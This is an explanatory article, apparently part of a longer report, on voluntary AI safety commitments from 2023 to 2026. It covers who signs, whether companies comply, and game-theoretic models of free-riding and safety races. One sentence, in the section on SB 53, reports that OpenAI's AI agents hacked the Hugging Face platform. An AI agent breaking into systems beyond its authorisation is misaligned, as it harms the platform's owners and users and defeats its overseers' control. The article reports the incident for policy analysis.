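# Voluntary AI safety commitments: how many companies take part, and whether they keep their promises

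## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and what counts as taking part

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that develops artificial intelligence to do something no law requires. A company might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, to publish its policy on severe risks, or to let government staff examine a model early. The White House secured the first major set of promises in July 2023, from seven companies, and other governments and international bodies soon set up their own schemes. People who study these schemes disagree about how many of the relevant developers they reach, whether the companies keep their promises, and why companies sign.

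The disagreement matters in the United States, where safety testing of frontier models (general-purpose models among the most capable of their time) still rests largely on promises. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that a federal agency crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards, whereas Washington has mostly trusted AI companies to police themselves. However, New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted. By early December 2026, members of Congress had also drafted three bills that would let a federal regulator block dangerous models, though none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that the bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, taking part is not entirely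 voluntary for some American companies.

CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists setting up voluntary agreements with developers as part of the centre's work.

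A signatory is a company that has formally joined a scheme, whatever it does afterwards. Compliance means doing what the commitment says, as far as outsiders can establish, and defection means breaking, weakening or leaving a commitment after joining. Free-riding means benefiting from other firms' commitments without joining, as when their promises calm the public or delay legislation.

A company can also comply with a commitment without changing its behaviour, if it promised only to continue what it was already doing.

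### Four kinds of scheme

Schemes differ most in what a company gives when it joins. In a pledge of principles, it promises to follow a list of aims and practices, usually stated in general language, and decides for itself how to meet them. The White House accord of September 2026 began as a pledge of this kind, a single page with four layers of safety controls. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had no penalties and no timeline. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The eight White House commitments of 2023 are longer and more detailed, but most of them are also pledges of principles.

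At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which risks a company tests for and what it will do when a threshold is reached. Outsiders can easily check whether a company published its framework by the agreed date, but it is much harder for them to find out whether the company follows it.

In a reporting scheme, companies answer a common set of questions about what they do. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs one for the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI. Common questions make companies easier to compare, but the answers are self-reported.

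Access agreements go furthest, because the company lets a government test the model itself. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). A month later Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a framework for government access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

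Companies commit to the most under such agreements, but the public can still learn very little about them. The White House finished the framework in August 2026, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

### From invitation to lasting practice

A scheme must get through six steps to make a lasting difference: invitation, signature, action, disclosure, verification and persistence. It can fail at any of them. One promise from 2023, to carry out external red-teaming, illustrates this. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things to find its weaknesses, and external red-teaming is done by people from outside the company. Red-teaming before release is one form of pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

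*Invitation.* The White House signed up companies in three rounds: seven in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. A developer that nobody approached had no promise about red-teaming to break. A failure to invite a developer is easy to miss because it leaves no refusal on record.

A company can attend the talks on a commitment without signing it. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch at which other chief executives agreed the 2026 accord, but neither company signed. For companies that do sign, the wording determines which models the commitment covers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, traced a change in the 2023 wording. In July the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. From September they covered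 models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Read literally, the July wording let a company that trailed the leaders keep releasing improved models without red-teaming them. The September wording covered those models but still left out any model weaker than the company's best, however many people might use it.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, commits companies to a red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts for all major public releases within scope. It lists risks to examine, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias. It does not specify how many experts a company must bring in, how long they get, what access they have, or what happens if they find something alarming. A company could meet the wording by hiring two contractors for a week to test a nearly finished product, or by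 giving a specialist laboratory three months to test a version without safeguards. The law firm Slaughter and May reported doubts in 2023 that the promise would add much, since the companies already red-teamed their models and the commitment gave no detail on what the testing would involve or who would do it.

*Disclosure.* Companies promised more disclosure about red-teaming than about most of their other 2023 commitments. They undertook to describe it in public reports and to include the results of adversarial testing. They made no such promise about security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a company could protect its weights well without telling anyone. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including one for external red-teaming, and gave a point only where a company's own public documents showed that it had met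 the indicator. A zero for external red-teaming could therefore mean that no outsiders tested the model, or that they did but the company published nothing adequate about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that it is fair to ask for public evidence because the promises were public and prominent.

*Verification.* Verification requires somebody independent of the company to confirm what outside experts tested, when, and with what access. A company's own report that the testing took place is only disclosure. The 2023 scheme had no verification step, and Wang and colleagues consider the lack of any monitoring mechanism its main design flaw. The 2026 accord started with a similar gap. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, but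 the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark that the agency helps build. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that no outsider can catch the agency's errors.

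*Persistence.* The 2023 signatories stated that they "intend" their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text sets no expiry date and no procedure for leaving. The commitments did not end when the Biden order on AI was revoked, so the red-teaming promise still stands on paper, although the administration that asked for it has left office. CAISI openly renegotiated its access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Competition can also weaken a commitment, because a developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut outside testing short. If disclosure and verification are weak, nobody outside the company will notice.

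### The problem of the denominator

Press reports usually give the number of companies that have signed. Six signed the September 2026 accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (some reports list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX). Whether six is many depends on how many could or should have signed. Coverage is the percentage of relevant developers on a stated list that have joined a scheme, and it can change greatly depending on which developers are listed.

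The most obvious way to measure coverage is by the share of invited firms that signed. If the invited firms were the six signatories plus Microsoft and Amazon, the accord's coverage is six out of eight, or 75 per cent. But the host of a scheme chooses whom to invite. A government that privately asks companies whether they would sign, and then invites only the willing ones, will always reach 100 per cent, even if most of the industry would refuse.

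Frontier developers are a better list to count against for anyone worried about the newest and least understood abilities, which tend to appear first in the most capable models. Using that list requires a definition of the frontier. Outsiders cannot apply the one in the June 2026 order, because the threshold is classified and, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out, the order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model. The number of signatories also needs care, because it includes companies that are not frontier developers. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Wang and colleagues observed that some of the 2023 commitments suited certain signatories badly because those companies largely do not develop models.

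The widest list includes all developers of capable models, even those about a year behind the leaders, those in other countries and those that publish their models' weights. This list is the right one if danger depends on what a model can do, since a model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as harmful when it comes from the tenth-best developer. The list also grows as methods spread and costs fall, so a scheme that keeps all its signatories can still cover a smaller share of developers each year.

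None of the three is correct for all purposes, but a claim about coverage that leaves its list unstated is close to meaningless.

### The main schemes, July 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the first White House commitments.
- **September 2023:** Eight more companies join them, and Canada launches a voluntary code for generative AI.
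- **October 2023:** The G7 countries publish a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.
- **November 2023:** At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, governments and leading developers back government testing of new models.
- **February 2024:** Technology companies at the Munich Security Conference sign an accord against deceptive AI content in elections.
- **May 2024:** Developers at the Seoul summit promise to publish safety frameworks.
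- **July 2024:** Apple joins the 2023 White House commitments.
- **August 2024:** The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **February 2025:** The OECD opens its reporting framework for the G7 code.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission publishes a code of practice that companies may sign to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act.
- **May 2026:** CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
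- **June 2026:** Trump's executive order calls for voluntary government access to covered frontier models.
- **August 2026:** The White House completes the voluntary testing framework, which Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described as a set of cybersecurity assessments.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
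- **December 2026:** The six accept their first deadlines, for auditors, internal safety teams, control standards and board reviews.

### Three views of what the schemes do

Supporters say voluntary schemes bring in the firms that matter, and do so faster than a legislature could. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the September accord a positive step in many ways but said it leaves questions open. Sceptics answer that companies sign commitments that require little of them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, ended a summary of the accord's terms with the words "police yourselves", and a promise on those terms need not require much. Another explanation is that companies join when a government they depend on wants them to, and stay out when it does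 not much care. The law firm Taft hinted at this in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), when it advised developers that taking part in the June framework might become an industry norm even though the framework is voluntary.

Supporters expect most frontier developers to join and to stay. Sceptics can accept that many companies will sign, but they expect some to leave once a scheme requires something burdensome, such as early access to a model. If participation depends on government pressure, the list of signatories should grow when officials push companies to join and stop growing when officials lose interest, however burdensome the commitments are.

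Supporters expect signatories to do most of what they promised, including the inconvenient parts. Sceptics expect them to do well on promises that match what they already do and poorly on the rest. Those who emphasise the role of outside pressure expect companies to keep the promises that officials monitor.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe what a signatory would have done had it not signed. The useful evidence comes from comparing the same company before and after it joined, the same company's response to an undemanding scheme and a demanding one, or the same scheme under two administrations. These comparisons will not always separate the explanations, since a government can press every large developer into signing a promise that places no burden on any of them.

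## The case for voluntary commitments

Some people want voluntary commitments now because a law will take years, while others prefer them to a law. Jeff Zients, President Biden's chief of staff, took the first view in July 2023. He said the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce the new White House commitments, but also that "we do need legislation" (Michigan Public, 2023).

President Trump is closer to the second group. On the day of the September 2026 accord, he told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But he and the companies wrote into the accord that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps".

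### Speed

A government can secure voluntary commitments in weeks, faster than Congress passes laws. Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, according to a White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the first commitments followed in July. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, gives the example of the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require a risk review before companies deploy AI in areas such as employment and housing. Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2024 and again in December 2025, but it had not reached a floor vote by September 2026. After the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus on AI legislation "elusive", Duball reported.

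Signing commitments quickly helps only if companies act on them before a law would have forced them to, and if legislators don't take the signing as a reason to wait. Duball described the accord as a stopgap until federal legislation, but noted that Trump opposes such legislation, so that could take a long time. Legislatures can move quickly, though. California passed its law on frontier models about a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill.

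The Biden administration pursued voluntary commitments and legislation at the same time. Officials said in July 2023 that they were working with Congress on a bill and would take executive action in the meantime. Biden issued the executive order that October, but Congress has still not passed the bill.

Peter Wildeford, who supports voluntary commitments, worries that AI's rapid progress is also an argument against them. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he pointed out that aviation had decades to turn good practice into rules, while AI often goes from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. He concluded that governments may have to regulate earlier than they normally would and accept the risk of worse rules.

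### Room to revise

Nobody yet knows which tests for dangerous abilities will prove most useful, and a statute written now could lock in the wrong ones. Juan Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, warned in the Washington Examiner against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology". Johnson said that technical change had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as a cautionary example. A full environmental review under the act can take more than four years, and these reviews have stalled clean-energy projects, contrary to the law's purpose.

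Voluntary commitments are easier to update. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies that signed at Seoul in 2024 agreed that their approaches "may evolve" and that they would publish updates explaining any changes and the reasons for them.

But a company can use the same freedom to weaken a promise. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford replies that the change may have been justified, in which case the flexibility was useful. He also argues that a company that backslides risks public anger and government action. This offers some protection, but, as he acknowledges, it depends on governments and the public paying attention. The freedom to revise commitments mostly benefits the company unless outsiders can see each revision and penalize bad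 ones.

### A small number of developers

If only a few companies can build the most dangerous models, a few signatures may be enough. Suppose sixty companies build capable models, but only six can build one that finds serious flaws in well-defended software. A scheme that those six sign covers 10 per cent of the companies and nearly all of that risk. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said at the signing of the 2026 accord that developers were "moving together as one". Leading companies had already set up a selective industry body for frontier safety in 2023. It limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models and show a strong commitment to their safety, according to Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*.

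The group stays small only until other companies catch up. After that, the leaders' promises can have achieved a delay at most. A year might be long enough for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but two months might not be. Supporters can reply that a scheme can grow with the industry, as the 2023 commitments did when they went from seven signatories to fifteen in two months. But a scheme first agreed among the largest companies may not suit later entrants. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the testing framework that the White House discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies that August.

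Even if the risk does lie with a few companies, that is not a reason to prefer voluntary commitments to laws, because regulating six companies is about as easy as bringing them together to make promises. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses.

### From promise to law

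In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, "strongly" supported the 2023 commitments and hoped they would "set the stage for binding and detailed commitments". Wildeford describes how voluntary policies could become binding. One company adopts a policy, governments persuade others to adopt similar ones, and the practice becomes normal. Legislators can then write it into law with some evidence that it works. Airlines, for example, adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and federal aviation rules later built on them.

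A common practice can have legal force even before a statute requires it. Courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers test for a certain danger, one that skips the test may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This could also affect some free-riders, because a court can compare a company with its competitors whether or not it signed a commitment.

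However, a voluntary promise may never become law. In one of two American cases that Liu compares, the Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012, intending to make it law. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry called it excessive, consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes, and it never found a sponsor.

A voluntary standard can become a requirement, as NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework did for US federal agencies. Auditors began organising their reviews of the agencies around it in 2016, and a 2017 executive order made it mandatory. Agencies that applied it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Contractors then adopted it too, and several states, including Ohio, gave companies that met recognised security standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

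Liu's explanation is that the government controlled the agencies' budgets and was a large customer of the contractors, but had no similar power over companies that collected personal data. Since the government also buys AI, she thinks it could repeat the cybersecurity approach. But that would mainly bind companies that want federal contracts. The NIST framework is still voluntary for most private infrastructure.

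Safety frameworks are an example from AI of a promise that became law. Anthropic published one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, other developers promised to publish their own. Under the summit's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), they were to set thresholds for severe risks, keep the risks below those thresholds, and assign staff and resources to the work. Many had published frameworks by the Paris summit.

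California then made frameworks compulsory with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described what followed the veto as a yearlong rethink, during which experts wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) for Newsom.

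SB 53 requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework if they have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the Seoul promise to explain revisions is now a legal duty. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

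SB 53 makes it riskier for companies to break their promises, but it does much less to stop them from making weak ones, because they still choose their own thresholds.

The European Union's approach is less direct. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but not to write a safety framework. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to adopt one and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements by other means. Those requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later.

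By late 2026, plaintiffs had cited SB 53 in a lawsuit against OpenAI over an incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They used the Act to argue that the agents' autonomy was no defence, according to Duball. Other states have followed California. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent incidents like the Hugging Face hack "a warning shot" in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But the state laws may not last, because the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* noted.

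This is good evidence that a voluntary practice can become law within about two years, but weaker evidence that the Seoul promises caused the law. California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Seoul, and it would already have required a written safety protocol. The bill that passed was closer than SB 1047 to what companies were already doing. The voluntary frameworks may have made a law possible by showing that the idea was practical, or they may have made a modest law look sufficient.

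### Sharing sensitive information

A developer may know things about its model that would help an attacker, and it may tell a partner more than it would tell a regulator with the power to punish it. Some evidence from 2023 supports this. After the May meeting, the companies asked the White House to host another, on cybersecurity threats. The Center for AI Safety also singled out information sharing, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, as a strength of the commitments.

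The reasoning behind the 2026 testing agreements is similar. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that officials wanted to understand the security implications of powerful models before release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, although the reviews could affect how and when a model came out.

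This works only if companies trust the government not to use what it learns against them, and events that summer gave them reason to doubt it. After Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. The company said it had tested them with officials and received assurances that they were safe. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) called the result "a licensing system in disguise".

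Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the testing. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House planned to share the details of its framework only with selected companies. Londoño objected in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that the public could not tell whether the evaluators were competent or whether a model had passed because of political favour. He accepted the usual defence of secrecy, that some details could help attackers, but saw no reason to hide which models the framework covers or what criteria it uses. Laws can allow secrecy too, and SB 53 lets companies redact what they publish to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

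### First step or substitute

Most of the people quoted so far want voluntary commitments to lead to firmer requirements. Liu calls the June 2026 executive order a good place to start but "a poor place to stop". OpenAI now takes a similar position. According to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?*, it said that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments" and asked for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, lists the White House commitments and CAISI's testing among the "building blocks". A large company may have its own reasons to want one federal law, especially if it would otherwise face a different law in each state. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" but did not say what should come next.

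Others have been more willing to let companies regulate themselves. *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, a 2023 article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, called industry self-regulation "a viable solution" for such a young field. Londoño, who broadly welcomed the 2026 accord, wrote that it "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard". Critics doubt that self-regulation will work without legal backing. Wheeler (2026) argued in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight, and the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) called for binding enforcement or federal oversight to support it.

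Londoño does want some legislation. In July he asked Congress for a statute that would limit what the executive branch can do to AI companies. In October he argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. By November he saw a chance for "light-touch" regulation, as he wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026), because any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Depending on how Congress worded it, such a law could override California's SB 53, including its requirement that companies follow the frameworks they publish.

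## The case that companies sign what costs them little

A company that signs a voluntary commitment gets favourable coverage and officials' goodwill the same day. The disadvantages come later, when testing delays a release or rivals learn from a published report what a model can do. Sceptics think vague wording lets companies keep the goodwill and avoid most of the disadvantages.

### Symbolic signing

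Critics raised this objection as soon as the White House announced the first commitments in July 2023. Consumer Watchdog's *The White House AI Guidelines* likened them to a "virtue signaling public relations move", since the companies were already doing much of what they promised. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group, said the commitments covered problems "comfortable to business as usual" and left out competition. She did not expect companies to volunteer for anything that would hurt their business models.

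Some conservatives had the same doubts. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the commitments were "toothless" and a potential "victory lap" for the Biden administration. If he was right, a government that hosts such a scheme also gets its political benefit as soon as companies sign, so it has little reason to hold out for stricter wording.

The Center for AI Safety backed the 2023 commitments as a step towards binding ones. But a year later, after the Seoul summit, it warned in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that companies could violate their safety frameworks "without serious repercussions", and that pressure for profit could weaken good intentions.

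When Wang and colleagues scored companies against the 2023 commitments, two of them separately judged each company on 30 indicators and disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements. They attributed the disagreement partly to the commitments' ambiguous wording and partly to uneven detail in the companies' documents. The promise to protect children, for example, could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring young children's use of a chatbot. A company has at least as much room as the scorers to interpret such a promise, and could do so in its own favour.

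Safety frameworks are longer and more technical, but they can be just as permissive. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, and finds that none demands a risk evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the internal safety advisory group, can make decisions without it and can reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees those decisions. The framework also allows OpenAI to release more dangerous systems, especially if other developers have done so.

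Part of this finding follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues remark that OpenAI's framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but by that standard no voluntary document could require anything of a company. They also find that the framework does not prioritise 21 of 24 categories of AI risk for evaluation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI meant the framework only for severe harms. The clauses on the chief executive's powers are better evidence, because clauses like these let a company overrule its safety advisers and still comply with its own framework.

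Some well-known companies did not sign at first, which is odd if signing requires so little of them. Robert Seamans of New York University noted that Apple and xAI were missing from the July 2023 list. The linguist Emily Bender suggested to Tech Brew (2023) that Nvidia and IBM might have stayed out because they were less enthusiastic about the idea of human-like AI. But Nvidia and IBM signed that September and Apple the following July, so these three may have been missing only because of the order in which the White House approached companies.

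### Stricter promises, fewer signatories

A simple example shows why a scheme can have many signatories but weak promises. Suppose ten firms could join a scheme. For each unit of strictness, compliance costs the first firm 1, the second firm 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth. Each firm that signs gains 6, so a firm joins if its total cost is 6 or less.

| Strictness | Firms that join | Total effort (firms × strictness) |
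|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |

At a strictness of 0.6, the tenth firm pays only 6, so all ten join. At 1, the firms with costs of 7 to 10 drop out. At 2, only the first three remain, paying 2, 4 and 6. Total effort is the same in all three schemes, but judged by membership, the first would look more than three times as successful as the third. Weakening the promise further, to 0.3, attracts no new firms and halves the effort.

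The example assumes that every signatory complies, that the reward is the same for all firms and all levels of strictness, and that one firm's effort is worth as much as another's. The last assumption matters a great deal because the strict scheme could cover most of the danger or very little of it, depending on which three firms join.

The equal totals also depend on costs being evenly spread. Suppose instead that five firms have costs of 1 and five have costs of 10. All ten join at a strictness of 0.6, for a total effort of 6. If the host raised strictness to 6, only the five low-cost firms would join, but total effort would rise to 30. A government that knew which firms had low costs would get more effort by writing a demanding promise for them than a loose one for everybody.

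A company may find a promise easy to keep because it already does what the promise requires. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar of the first seven White House signatories, whose business practices they think fit the commitments better than those of later signatories. In that case, the total includes work the companies would have done anyway.

### Free-riding

In the example, a firm gains only from its own signature. But some benefits of safety reach everyone, since a company that prevents a disaster also spares its rivals. Each company would then prefer that the others do the work.

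In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem for treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains his model using ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country gains from the total cut in pollution, Q, and pays for its own cut, q. Its net benefit is wQ − cq²/2, where w is the value of a unit of reduction and c sets how fast costs rise.

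Countries that sign choose their cuts together to maximise their joint benefit, while each country that doesn't sign maximises its own. Any country can join or leave, and an agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, the benefits are as follows.

| Signatories | Benefit to each signatory | Benefit to each outsider | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
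| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Everyone would be far better off if all ten countries signed. But a country outside a three-member agreement gets a payoff of 6,200 and would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement stops at three countries and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. The only deterrent to free-riding is that the remaining members cut pollution less when a country leaves, and with many countries involved, one departure changes little.

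The number three comes from this particular cost formula. With other formulas, stable agreements can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. More generally, according to the FAO, agreements with many signatories are unlikely to require much more than the signatories would have done anyway. When cooperation would bring large gains, countries are also strongly tempted to free-ride, which makes large agreements unstable.

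The FAO applied this argument to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which almost every country had signed. One would expect that many signatures if the convention achieved full cooperation, but also if it merely wrote down existing policy. Likewise, a long list of AI companies signing a commitment could mean that they are cooperating fully or that the commitment only describes what they already do.

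### Cutting safety to finish first

Barrett's outsiders save money but gain no competitive advantage. AI developers, however, compete with each other, so a company that skips a month of testing may also take a rival's customers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version of this competition, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything.

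In their model, n teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

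Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes the team more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, and it wins one time in n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety.

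With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity, e, lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a close race tempts the leader to cut corners on safety.

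This model doesn't include promises, but it adds to the sceptics' case a reason why a promise can become harder to keep. A company might sign when it is comfortably ahead and has little to lose by testing, then have much more to lose once a competitor is weeks behind. The passage in OpenAI's framework about other developers' releases addresses that situation.

### Promises backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by adding promises, and penalties for breaking them, to a model of an AI race. Pairs of players from a population of 100 develop AI over many rounds. Safe development costs money and is slower than unsafe development, which is free, but a player who wins by developing unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. Players tend to copy the strategies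 that earn the most.

In the model, if unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development and the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, but self-interest leads them to take the risk. When the chance of disaster is higher, players choose safety anyway. When it is lower, risk-taking counts in the model as useful innovation that a regulator should leave alone.

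Two players can agree to be safe before they play. Some agree and keep the agreement, some agree and then cheat, and others refuse to commit and play either safely or unsafely. A fifth type keeps the agreement and punishes a partner who cheats, which slows both players down. Refusing to commit carries no penalty.

When punishing slowed the punisher only a little, players who kept their promises and punished cheats dominated the lower part of the conflict range, and players who acted safely without any agreement dominated the upper part. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. A penalty from an outside institution had much the same effect as one from other players, although halving it weakened the results in the conflict range.

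Han and colleagues see an advantage in voluntary commitments over punishing all unsafe development. A regulator rarely knows how risky a new technology is, and if the risk turns out to be low, blanket punishment suppresses useful work. Voluntary commitments leave developers who openly take risks unpunished. That is attractive only if the risk is low or if developers gain nothing by openly refusing to commit. In the main version of the model, they often gain nothing, because players who were willing to commit drop their own precautions when their partner refuses. The White House and Seoul commitments contain no such condition, and few people would want a company to stop testing because a rival had not signed. Han and colleagues report similar safety results in a version of the model without this condition.

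A penalty for breaking promises can also reduce the number of signatories. If firms in the ten-firm example can break their promises and strictness stays at 1, all ten sign without a penalty and none complies. With a penalty of 4, all ten still sign because the reward of 6 is larger, but only the four with compliance costs of 4 or less comply. With a penalty of 7, the penalty exceeds the reward, so only six firms sign and all six comply. Compared with having no penalty, the scheme has four fewer signatories, but total effort rises from 0 to 6.

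Rewards for compliance avoid this problem because they also give firms a reason to join. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, Han (2021) modelled joining and complying as separate decisions and found that rewarding compliance promotes cooperation better than punishing breaches if the budget is large enough.

### Who could punish a company

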